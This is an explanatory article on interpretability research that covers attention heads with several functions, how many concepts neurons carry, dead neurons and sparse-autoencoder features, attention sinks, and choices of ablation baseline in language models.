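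A general description of an attention head has low recall if the head often attends strongly on text that doesn't fit the description, and low precision if the head often fails to attend on text that does. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying heads on ordinary text. It shows where a head attends across a large dataset and lets users test guesses on new sentences or split a single attention score into features. The researchers used it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that earlier papers had described based on one task.

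### A head with three jobs

One of these heads, in an early layer, helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviors on ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends from later pieces of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviors account for most of the examples they looked at.

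The tokens alone don't prove that the head has three separate jobs, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where the head's output was largest. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each set. In all three sets, the jobs formed separate clusters.

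Clusters like these are useful hints but can mislead. Suppose a head's queries are (10, 1) for years and (−10, 1) for long words, and all its keys have the form (0, k). The queries form two clusters, yet each key gets the same score from both because only the second coordinate affects the score. Different jobs can also fail to form separate clusters if they differ only in directions PCA leaves out. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one job and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues would like to see someone do this.

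Even a correct list of a component's jobs can leave the limits of each job unknown. The head from the previous section joins the two parts of a year only up to 1986. Luger and colleagues discovered this limit by trying different years in a fixed prompt. A list of the head's strongest examples could not have shown it, because the list contains only years for which the head does attend. The QK attributions didn't show it either, because they explained each example by a key feature for "1" and a query feature for the three-digit ending, and that explanation would apply just as well to 1990. The description "joins the two parts of a year" fails for only 13 of the 1,000 possible years, but those are recent years that presumably come up often. Trying every year was feasible because there are only 1,000, but most descriptions cover far too many inputs to test each one.

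### A head whose job is hard to state

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions gave a different result. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and it was hard to tell from the attention patterns what they had in common. PCA didn't help, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. That could mean that the head has a single job, or that PCA can't separate its jobs.

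Luger and colleagues therefore looked at the features behind individual attention scores. They already knew the pairing of "about to answer" with "correct answer" from multiple-choice questions, and they found similar pairings in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key features marked some content as relevant, the query features indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV part copied it.

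The three cases use different features, however, so the head might have many jobs that merely resemble one another. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction afterward. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the residual stream, and the key matrix turns them into (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, rises from 0 to 0.8, so the head treats two unrelated features as nearly the same. This is roughly what happened with "correct answer" and features that mark relevant content in other contexts. When Luger and colleagues did the same analysis for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

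Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function. They are not fully convinced, partly because they examined only a handful of examples, but mainly because they lack a hypothesis precise enough to test. Almost anything a head copies can seem relevant afterwards. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing findings against explicit alternatives, and the obvious alternative here is that the head has several separate functions with a common form. Choosing between the two would require a description that predicts where the head will attend in a new text, so that a person or a grader model could spot exceptions.

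### A rule that works better on test sentences

For the third head, Luger and colleagues did find a precise rule. The tokens it attends to and from most are mainly places, with some people and teams. In one text about basketball, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although the Nets are the team most associated with Jason Kidd. This suggested that the head might avoid attending between things that belong together, so they wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

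They then generated 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in a certain country, when one is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If geography made no difference, this would happen in about 20% of them.

The head's weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the averages so that only differences between places remained. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act on them, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17. The head thus turns a positive similarity into a negative one, which lowers the scores of a country's own cities, so the foreign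 city gets more of the attention after the softmax.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but the rule describes the head's behaviour on ordinary text poorly. Some of the head's natural examples don't involve places, and others contain only places from one region, with no odd one out. The rule has high precision on sentences written to fit it, but its recall on ordinary text seems low.

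One of the confusing examples fit better than it first appeared to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. According to QK attribution, the pair that contributed most to the score combined a query feature for Ivory Coast with a key feature for Zambia. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, to "a". This connection can't be guessed from the words alone, because the information at a position is often about something other than the token there.

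When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10, and with 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head therefore attends less when the two places match, as the rule predicts. But 0.27 is also far below the original 0.87, so the mismatch alone can't explain why that weight was so high. Here the head also attended *from* the place that didn't fit, while in the test sentences it attended *to* the one that didn't fit.

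All these analyses cover one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss a head that follows an order of priority. A head could attend to A whenever A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. Someone who had seen only texts without A would describe it as a head that attends to B. Luger and colleagues don't know how common this is.

Case studies from a single model can't show how often attention heads perform several functions. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which should make a wider survey easier. However, the open-source release doesn't let users type in new text, as Luger and colleagues did to test their guesses about places.

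### Counting a neuron's jobs

An attention head that does several jobs can keep them distinguishable, because its output can point in a different direction for each one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron only adds a multiple of one fixed vector. Luger and colleagues conclude that a neuron with several unrelated meanings needs other neurons to make clear which meaning applies, and they call this superposition by definition.

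The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the narrower definition of superposition given earlier, which requires more features than neurons. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron is active on both, but there are only two features for two neurons, and their directions are at right angles. A neuron with several meanings is therefore not enough evidence that a network has more features than neurons.

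A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread said that individual neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand because so many respond to unrelated things. For instance, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Studies from 2026 differ on how typical such neurons are.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. To count them, an AI agent reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible clue. A second agent splits the explanation into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings into concepts. Another agent then rewrites the explanation of each concept to better predict the neuron's activations.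 This rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10.

That last step improves the wording but never changes the number of concepts. The count therefore depends on how many clues the first agent wrote down and how finely the algorithm groups them. The explanations were also fairly weak for Llama, the model with the highest counts, with final correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Some of the extra concepts may be different descriptions of the same thing.

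Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the best-known early example of superposition in 2019 but now thinks it was a misreading. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of cases had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

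A neuron's meanings may be related in ways that only its training history reveals. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count these as unrelated meanings, but its history suggests that one function gradually broadened. Some apparent extra functions also come from the tools used to study neurons. A neuron for the Titanic often detected that the next word would be "boat", but the tool looked only at the preceding words, so the neuron seemed to respond to unrelated text.

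The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. Cammarata says the exact percentage varies with such choices and warns against relying on it too heavily.

A companion paper by Tigges and colleagues gives some reason to concentrate on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each pass through the model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also counted jobs differently, by tracing which earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single job or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they describe some as "genuinely polysemantic".

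### Where the neuron studies disagree

In Part 1 of their work, Shone and Dunlap started from a neuron's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate, because the two measure different things.

| Study | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B | Groups of conditions in a description of the neuron's strongest texts | 2.2 to 5.5 per neuron on average |
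| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Main jobs for each sign of the activation | One in about 90% of cases |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ways of interacting with other components | One, or one dominant, for most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unrelated concepts added at the same time | Two in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The neuron that promotes "John" shows how several of these results can be true together. Counting its concepts by input would probably give two, the password-cracking tool and the Gospel, while counting them by output gives one. So Llama-3.1-8B can have neurons with several kinds of input, as Liu and colleagues found, even if those neurons almost never add two unrelated concepts at once.

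The 1% figure is also a percentage of occasions rather than neurons. A gated neuron can add its vector on some texts and subtract it on others. Those might be two different functions, but they would not raise the figure because they can never occur at the same time.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' vectors with the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages the model's response to small changes over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A more basic worry is that a direction may not have just one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector for this purpose,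 so ordinary neurons may not behave that way, but a readout at one strength may not hold at another.

Liu and colleagues do disagree with Cammarata, since both start mainly from the text that activates a neuron. Part of the gap is surely about definitions. "Diy" and "do it yourself" could count as two concepts in one study and as a job with an offshoot in the other. The models also differ, and in NeuronScope the choice of model alone roughly doubled the count. Neither study settles the remaining factual question of whether the things that activate a typical neuron are related, because neither applied both methods to the same neurons.

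inneratom-ai (2026) replies to Goodfire's work in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and promises a labelling study to test the 90% estimate, but has so far tested only how many neurons a model needs. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. That share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons that had to stay on rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A prediction can depend on that many neurons even if each has one job, so these results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate. But they do mean that the model Tigges and colleagues studied is unusual in needing so few of its neurons. Even in that model, the share kept rises from about 8% to 18% if one includes a block of neurons that they left untouched.

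Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The reply also points out that a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens sent there, so it may seem to have a narrow job because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

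All of these counts also depend on the texts that researchers examined. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that explanations matter most in situations nobody has seen before, and suggests testing them on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Using only a neuron's description, Tigges and colleagues could write passages that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions can predict strong activations on new text, but such passages fit the description by design. To find a function that the description leaves out, researchers would have to search for text that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't fit the description.

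## What it means for a neuron or a head to be off

Descriptions of a component usually start from text on which it is active. But most components are inactive on most text, and some are inactive on all the text anyone has run through the model. Papers call such components dead, dormant, inactive or redundant, and often use the same word for quite different findings.

### Five kinds of inactivity

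| Kind | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Dead | The unit was never active on the data examined |
| Provably inactive | The unit is off for every input in a stated range |
| Rarely active | The unit is active on a very small share of inputs |
| Dormant | The component is off on some kinds of text and active on others |
| Constant | The component's output is nearly the same on every input, but it isn't zero |

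Whether a unit counts as dead depends on the dataset. If a unit is active on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no activation in N tokens is (1 − p)^N. A neuron active on one token in 10 million has a 14% chance of looking dead in a sample of 20 million tokens, although it would be active about 100,000 times in a trillion tokens of training data. Real activations come in clusters, which makes a sample more likely to miss them all. The result also depends on which token positions researchers include. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports neurons that are active only at the first few positions of a text. These would look dead to anyone who skipped the beginning of each text.

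To prove that a unit is off, we have to reason from its weights, and the result depends on which inputs we allow. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights (3, 4) and a bias of −9, and we allow any input vector of length up to 2. The weight vector has length 5, so the largest possible value before the ReLU is 5 × 2 − 9 = 1, at the input (1.2, 1.6). We therefore can't prove that the neuron is off, even if no text ever produces a vector near (1.2, 1.6). With a bias of −11, the largest value is −1, so the neuron is off for every allowed input. But if we allow vectors of length up to 3, the largest value rises to 4 and the proof no longer holds.

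The line between rarely active and dormant depends on how we divide text into kinds, so calling a neuron dormant is informative only if we name the kinds in advance. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from Basque text, and a neuron is active on half of those tokens and no others. A second neuron is active only on the word "nevertheless" and has the same overall rate, one token in 20,000. It seems natural to call only the Basque neuron dormant, because the language of a text tells us whether to expect any activity. But the second neuron is dormant too if we count "texts that contain *nevertheless*" as a kind of text.

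A unit with a constant activation is easy to mistake for a busy one, and it can also look dead. If its activation is 5 on every token, it is always active but carries no information about the input, and a fixed bias could replace it. The smooth functions GELU and SiLU, which many models use instead of ReLU, almost never give exactly zero, so researchers need a threshold for calling a neuron dead. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) counts a neuron in these models as dead if its activation always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. But a neuron's effect on the residual stream is its activation times its output vector. A neuron with a steady activation of 0.09 and an output vector of length 50 would count as dead, even though it adds a vector of length 4.5 at every position. If a neuron's activation peaks at 0.2 and its output vector has length 0.1, it never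 adds more than 0.02 but would count as alive.

### Dead neurons in language models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis made the best-known count of neurons that never activate, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, code, law, medicine and mathematics. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were never active on this text. Such dead neurons were more common in larger models and appeared only in the first half of the network.

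Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly process simple patterns such as individual words. These patterns are few enough that many can have their own neurons in a large model, and the 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that each detect just a few specific tokens. On this view, some of the "dead" neurons may be reserved for patterns that the sample did not contain. The researchers could not distinguish these from neurons that no input can activate.

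The share of dead neurons varies widely among later models. Singh and Sajjad examined the first, middle and last layers of several models on five task datasets. About a fifth of first-layer neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, but almost none were dead in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models. Phi-2 uses GELU, so ReLU is not the only cause of dead neurons.

The training method can also affect whether neurons die. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Muon evens out the strength of a layer's gradient matrix across directions, but not across neurons. A neuron with small gradients can therefore keep getting small updates, contribute little, and go on having small gradients. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, they found about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, nearly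 all in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, 28.6% of the first-layer neurons were dead.

| Study | Model and layers | Share dead | What "dead" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT-66B, worst layers | Over 70% | Always exactly zero |
| Singh and Sajjad | OPT-6.7B, first layer | 23.4% | Always exactly zero |
| Singh and Sajjad | Phi-2, first layer | 21.5% | Always within ±0.1 |
| Singh and Sajjad | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5, three layers each | 0.05% or less | Always within ±0.1 |
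| Dewulf and colleagues | Rnj-1, all layers | 1.1% | Weak activations and almost no learning signal |
| Dewulf and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2, first layer | 28.6% | Weak activations and almost no learning signal |

The last definition is quite different from the others. A neuron counts as dead if its typical activation is below 5% of the layer's median and its share of the would-be weight updates is below 1% of the average, so a dead neuron may never be exactly zero. Unlike the older study, Dewulf and colleagues compared the dead neurons across datasets. In Rnj-1, 99.8% of them were dead on all four datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics. It is therefore unlikely that many of them specialise in one of these broad kinds of text, though a neuron that responds only to something very rare would still count as dead. Dewulf and colleagues call the evidence from these two models preliminary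 because they could not observe the original training. In their own training runs, an optimizer that gives every neuron an update of the same size prevented neurons from dying.

Sparsity, the share of neurons that are off on a given token, is a different measure from these figures. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU models with a penalty on activations. In a model with 5,632 neurons per layer, the average number active on a token fell from 911 to fewer than 30, while the model's loss rose by less than 2%. If all the neurons were active equally often, each would be active on roughly one token in 190, and none would be dead. The number of active neurons also varied widely between tokens. Under the strongest penalty, the average was below one neuron per layer, but a few tokens still activated several hundred.

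### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Dead units are a bigger problem in sparse autoencoders, because researchers train these to have as many useful features as possible. If 70% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, only 9,600 are left to describe the model. Dead features also tend to stay dead, because a ReLU unit that is off on every input has zero gradient, and ordinary training cannot change the weights that keep it off.

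The share of dead features depends heavily on the model under study. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on many models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, while over 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They traced most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ. At the start of training, a feature with encoder vector w has the value

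w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

before the ReLU. The first term is the same for every input and only the second responds to the input. In their example, one dimension of x is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets 10 from it on every input, so it is always on. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never on. The same cause thus produces both dead features and nearly constant ones.

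Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. A feature is dead if its fixed term is so negative that even the most favourable of N inputs can't bring the total above zero. With random starting weights and roughly normal activations, the share of such features is

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. For γ = 1 the share is about 0.001%. It rises to 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, and it can never exceed 50%, because about half of random vectors point towards μ.

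In many autoencoders, a feature can be dead even if its values are positive. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations on each input, so a feature that never ranks among them is dead. When μ dominates, the same k features rank highest on almost every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the corresponding formula gives 98% dead for γ = 15. This is close to the result for AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15 and 98% of features were dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for features that the ReLU keeps off and 0.89 for those that never rank in the top k.

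Researchers have several ways to revive dead features. *Resampling* gives them new weights that point towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. *Ghost gradients* and the *AuxK* loss give them a training signal by computing a reconstruction from the dead features alone. In AuxK, the dead features are trained to reconstruct whatever the live ones left out. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies autoencoders to medical search, such a loss cut the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Without the extra loss, raising the number of active features per input from 64 to 256 reduced the share of dead features from 29% to 4%.

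Simon and colleagues explain why AuxK doesn't always work. It helps features that lose the competition, but a feature with a large negative fixed term recovers only once the autoencoder's bias has learned to cancel μ. When γ was high, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million training steps. Subtracting the average activation from the data before training solves this. On AlphaFold3, it reduced dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Some features stayed dead in a few layers where nearly all the variation lies along a handful of directions.

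Since features can revive, the number counted as dead depends on how long they are observed. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature dead if it stays off for 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, and also reports the share of dead features that become active in the next window. Counting over a single batch gave noisy results because it often marked features for rare concepts as dead.

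### Why a head cannot simply switch off

A ReLU neuron can output exactly zero, but an ordinary attention head has no equivalent off state. Its attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so it always has to attend to something, and lowering all its scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights.

The output can still be small. Value vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so a head that puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has an output of length only 0.1. All the value vectors could also be short. The solution that language models usually learn is an attention sink, often the first token, with a value vector close to zero. If the weight on the sink is 0.99, its value has length 0.02, and no other value is longer than 1, the output has length at most

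0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.03.

The head is then quiet, although its attention pattern shows it reading the first token with great confidence.

If the sink instead has a value vector v of length 1, the output is 0.99v plus a remainder of length at most 0.01, so its length is at least 0.98 and it never differs from v by more than 0.02. The attention pattern is the same as before, but the output is now nearly constant rather than nearly zero. In a language model, the attention mask lets the first position read only itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, the value vector there is identical for every text.

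Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove the converse. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector has length at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.03 and V = 1, the limit is about 0.04. When nearly all the attention is on one token, the other tokens' values get too little weight to cancel that token's value, so the head's output can be small only if that value is small.

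A head that is inactive at some positions is usually active at others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. A head in Gemma 7B switches on and off within a single text. It is active at apostrophes and attends to the first token everywhere else, so it is off at most positions in nearly every text.

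#### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this behaviour into a mathematical task. Each sequence has a first token without content, one trigger token at a random later position, and ordinary tokens with random content. The network has to output zero at every position except the trigger, where it has to output the average of all the tokens after the first one up to the trigger.

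For a single softmax attention layer, Ran-Milo proves that as the largest error goes to zero, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. Without this sink, the layer could output zero only by attending to ordinary tokens whose value vectors are close to zero, but those same vectors must carry the tokens' content at the trigger. Only the first token can have a value vector of zero without losing information the layer needs.

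For models with several attention layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. *ReLU attention*, which replaces the softmax with a ReLU so that every weight can be zero, can do the task perfectly without attending to the first token. Small models trained on the task behaved as the theorems predict.

This is good evidence that sinks come from the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, at least for heads that must do nothing by default. It doesn't show that every sink in a real model exists to let a head do nothing, because the theorems cover one artificial task and attention-only networks.

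Some recent models do have a way to turn a head off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds the exponential of a learned sink score to the softmax denominator, so the attention weights can add up to less than 1. If three tokens each have a score of 0 and the sink score is 5, the three weights add up to only 3 / (3 + e⁵) ≈ 0.02. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate between 0 and 1. The usual attention sink on the first token disappears in both designs.

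### What attention sinks do

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, regard sinks as places where a head puts attention it has no use for. They removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing the heads that read most from the first token hardly affected accuracy, especially in deeper layers. Removing the top 12.5% of heads by this measure lowered Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tasks only from 0.648 to 0.641. Removing 25% from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average accuracy more, from 0.673 to 0.631. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. The removed heads had evidently been doing something that the multiple-choice tasks mostly did not measure.

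Fu and colleagues think of the sink as a gate. If the sink's value is zero and its attention weight is A, the head's output equals (1 − A) times the weighted average over the other tokens. The head therefore contributes less at positions where it attends more to the sink. They found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several ordinary models, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance.

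In both accounts, the sink itself contributes almost nothing, but the two accounts differ on whether a high sink weight makes a head expendable. A head might put 0.99 of its weight on the sink at 95% of positions and 0.1 at the other 5%. Its average sink weight is about 0.95, so Sok and colleagues would rank it high for removal. According to the gate account, the head does its job at the rare positions. The two accounts are compatible if many high-sink heads are redundant and some are specialists, which would also explain the rise in Llama's perplexity.

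Fesser and colleagues present evidence for another use, which they call *broadcast*. In broadcast, the sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that reads it. They studied vision transformers, which process image patches instead of tokens, and found both uses in the same model. In DINOv2-giant, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had vectors of normal length.

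They then changed the sinks' values to see what depended on them. Replacing a short value with zero or with another sink's value barely changed the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution also affected the representations. Replacing its value with another sink's had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's.

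Broadcast should be less useful at the first token of a language model. Positions in a vision transformer can attend in both directions, so a sink can collect information about the whole image before other positions attend to the sink. The first token in a language model has no information about the text that follows, so it could only broadcast a constant. Language models also have sinks at later tokens, such as punctuation marks, and these could carry information about the text before them.

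Some other accounts explain how sinks arise rather than what they do. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), groups the explanations into four kinds, which it treats as complementary: the limits of softmax, circuits built from unusually large activations, a built-in bias in attention, and a fixed point that organises the geometry of the representations. The details differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's response to the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink, but other models that lack one or more of them still have sinks.

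### Testing whether a head is inactive

If a head with an attention sink can produce either little or no output or a constant one, its attention weights alone can't show whether it is inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six measures, each based on a different part of the head.

| Measure | A head looks inactive if the measure is |
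|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights (how spread out they are) | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head output | Low |

They also divided each measure by its average over the heads in the same layer, bringing the total to 12 measures. They tested these on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. For each question, they computed the scores, set the output of every head whose score was beyond a chosen threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. The heads removed could differ from one question to the next.

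On average, 12.2% of heads could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, compared with 4.6% when heads were chosen by their attention weight on the first token. A head's average output length relative to the layer was the best measure for 8 of the 14 models and among the best three for 13. The gap between output length and first-token weight was largest for OLMo. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 19.5% of heads could be removed when chosen by output length, but only 1.5% when chosen by first-token weight. First-token weight did slightly better in three models, including Qwen2.5-14B.

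The 12.2% is probably a little optimistic, because it uses whichever of the new measures worked best on each model, judged on the same exam. It also covers only one kind of task, and a model can keep most of its exam performance while getting much worse at predicting text, as the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B showed.

Output length is also an imperfect measure of whether a head is off. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure it before the output matrix, which can stretch or shrink the result before it reaches the residual stream. Averaging over positions can also make a rarely active head look off. If a head's output has length 2 at one token in 200 and 0.01 elsewhere, the average is only 0.02, even though the head may be crucial at that one token. Finally, a head with a long but constant output counts as fully active.

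These results don't directly contradict those of Sok and colleagues, who found first-token weight to be a good guide to which heads to remove. Sok and colleagues removed the same heads for every input, did not test OLMo, and compared their method with other pruning methods rather than with output length. In Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies used, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 8.6% of heads by first-token weight and 17.1% by output length.

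### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. The three usual replacements are zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its value on another input. Suppose a unit's activation has average m and variance s². The average squared change is then

- m² + s² when the replacement is zero,
- s² when it is the average, and
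- 2s² when it is the value on another, randomly chosen input, because both values vary.

| Unit | Zero | Average | Another input's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average 0, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 on one input in 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The constant unit looks vital when we set it to zero and idle under the other two replacements. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + x − 5), where a is the constant unit's activation and x is a signal between 0 and 2. With a = 5, the neuron outputs x. If we set a to zero, the neuron is off for every input and the signal is lost. If we replace a with its average, nothing changes.

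Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The later neuron depends on the 5, so the unit matters to the network as it stands. The 5 doesn't depend on the input, though, so the only thing to explain is why it stays at 5. The same applies to a head that reads almost entirely from a sink with a long, fixed value vector. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues replaced head outputs with zero, so their test would tend to keep such a head, even though a constant could replace its output.

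*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, compares ways of replacing individual numbers in head outputs. Most of these numbers vary around zero, but a minority are centred elsewhere, and some have distributions with two peaks. The paper therefore adds a fourth option, which is to replace a number with its most common value. The researchers replaced a random half of the numbers and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right.

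| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Value on another input | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

The order fits the calculation above. Zero is only slightly worse than the average because most of the numbers average close to zero, and values from other inputs add noise. Pochinkov and colleagues took those values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which probably made the damage worse. Causal scrubbing uses a more carefully chosen input. In a vision transformer, the results did not differ significantly between zero, the average and the most common value.

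Replacing a component's output with its average can mislead when the component is dormant. The Llama head that is active on code and quiet on Wikipedia normally adds almost nothing on Wikipedia articles, but an average over both would add part of its usual output on code to every article. The model might then get worse on Wikipedia even though it doesn't need the head there. Zero or an average over Wikipedia alone is a better baseline in this case.

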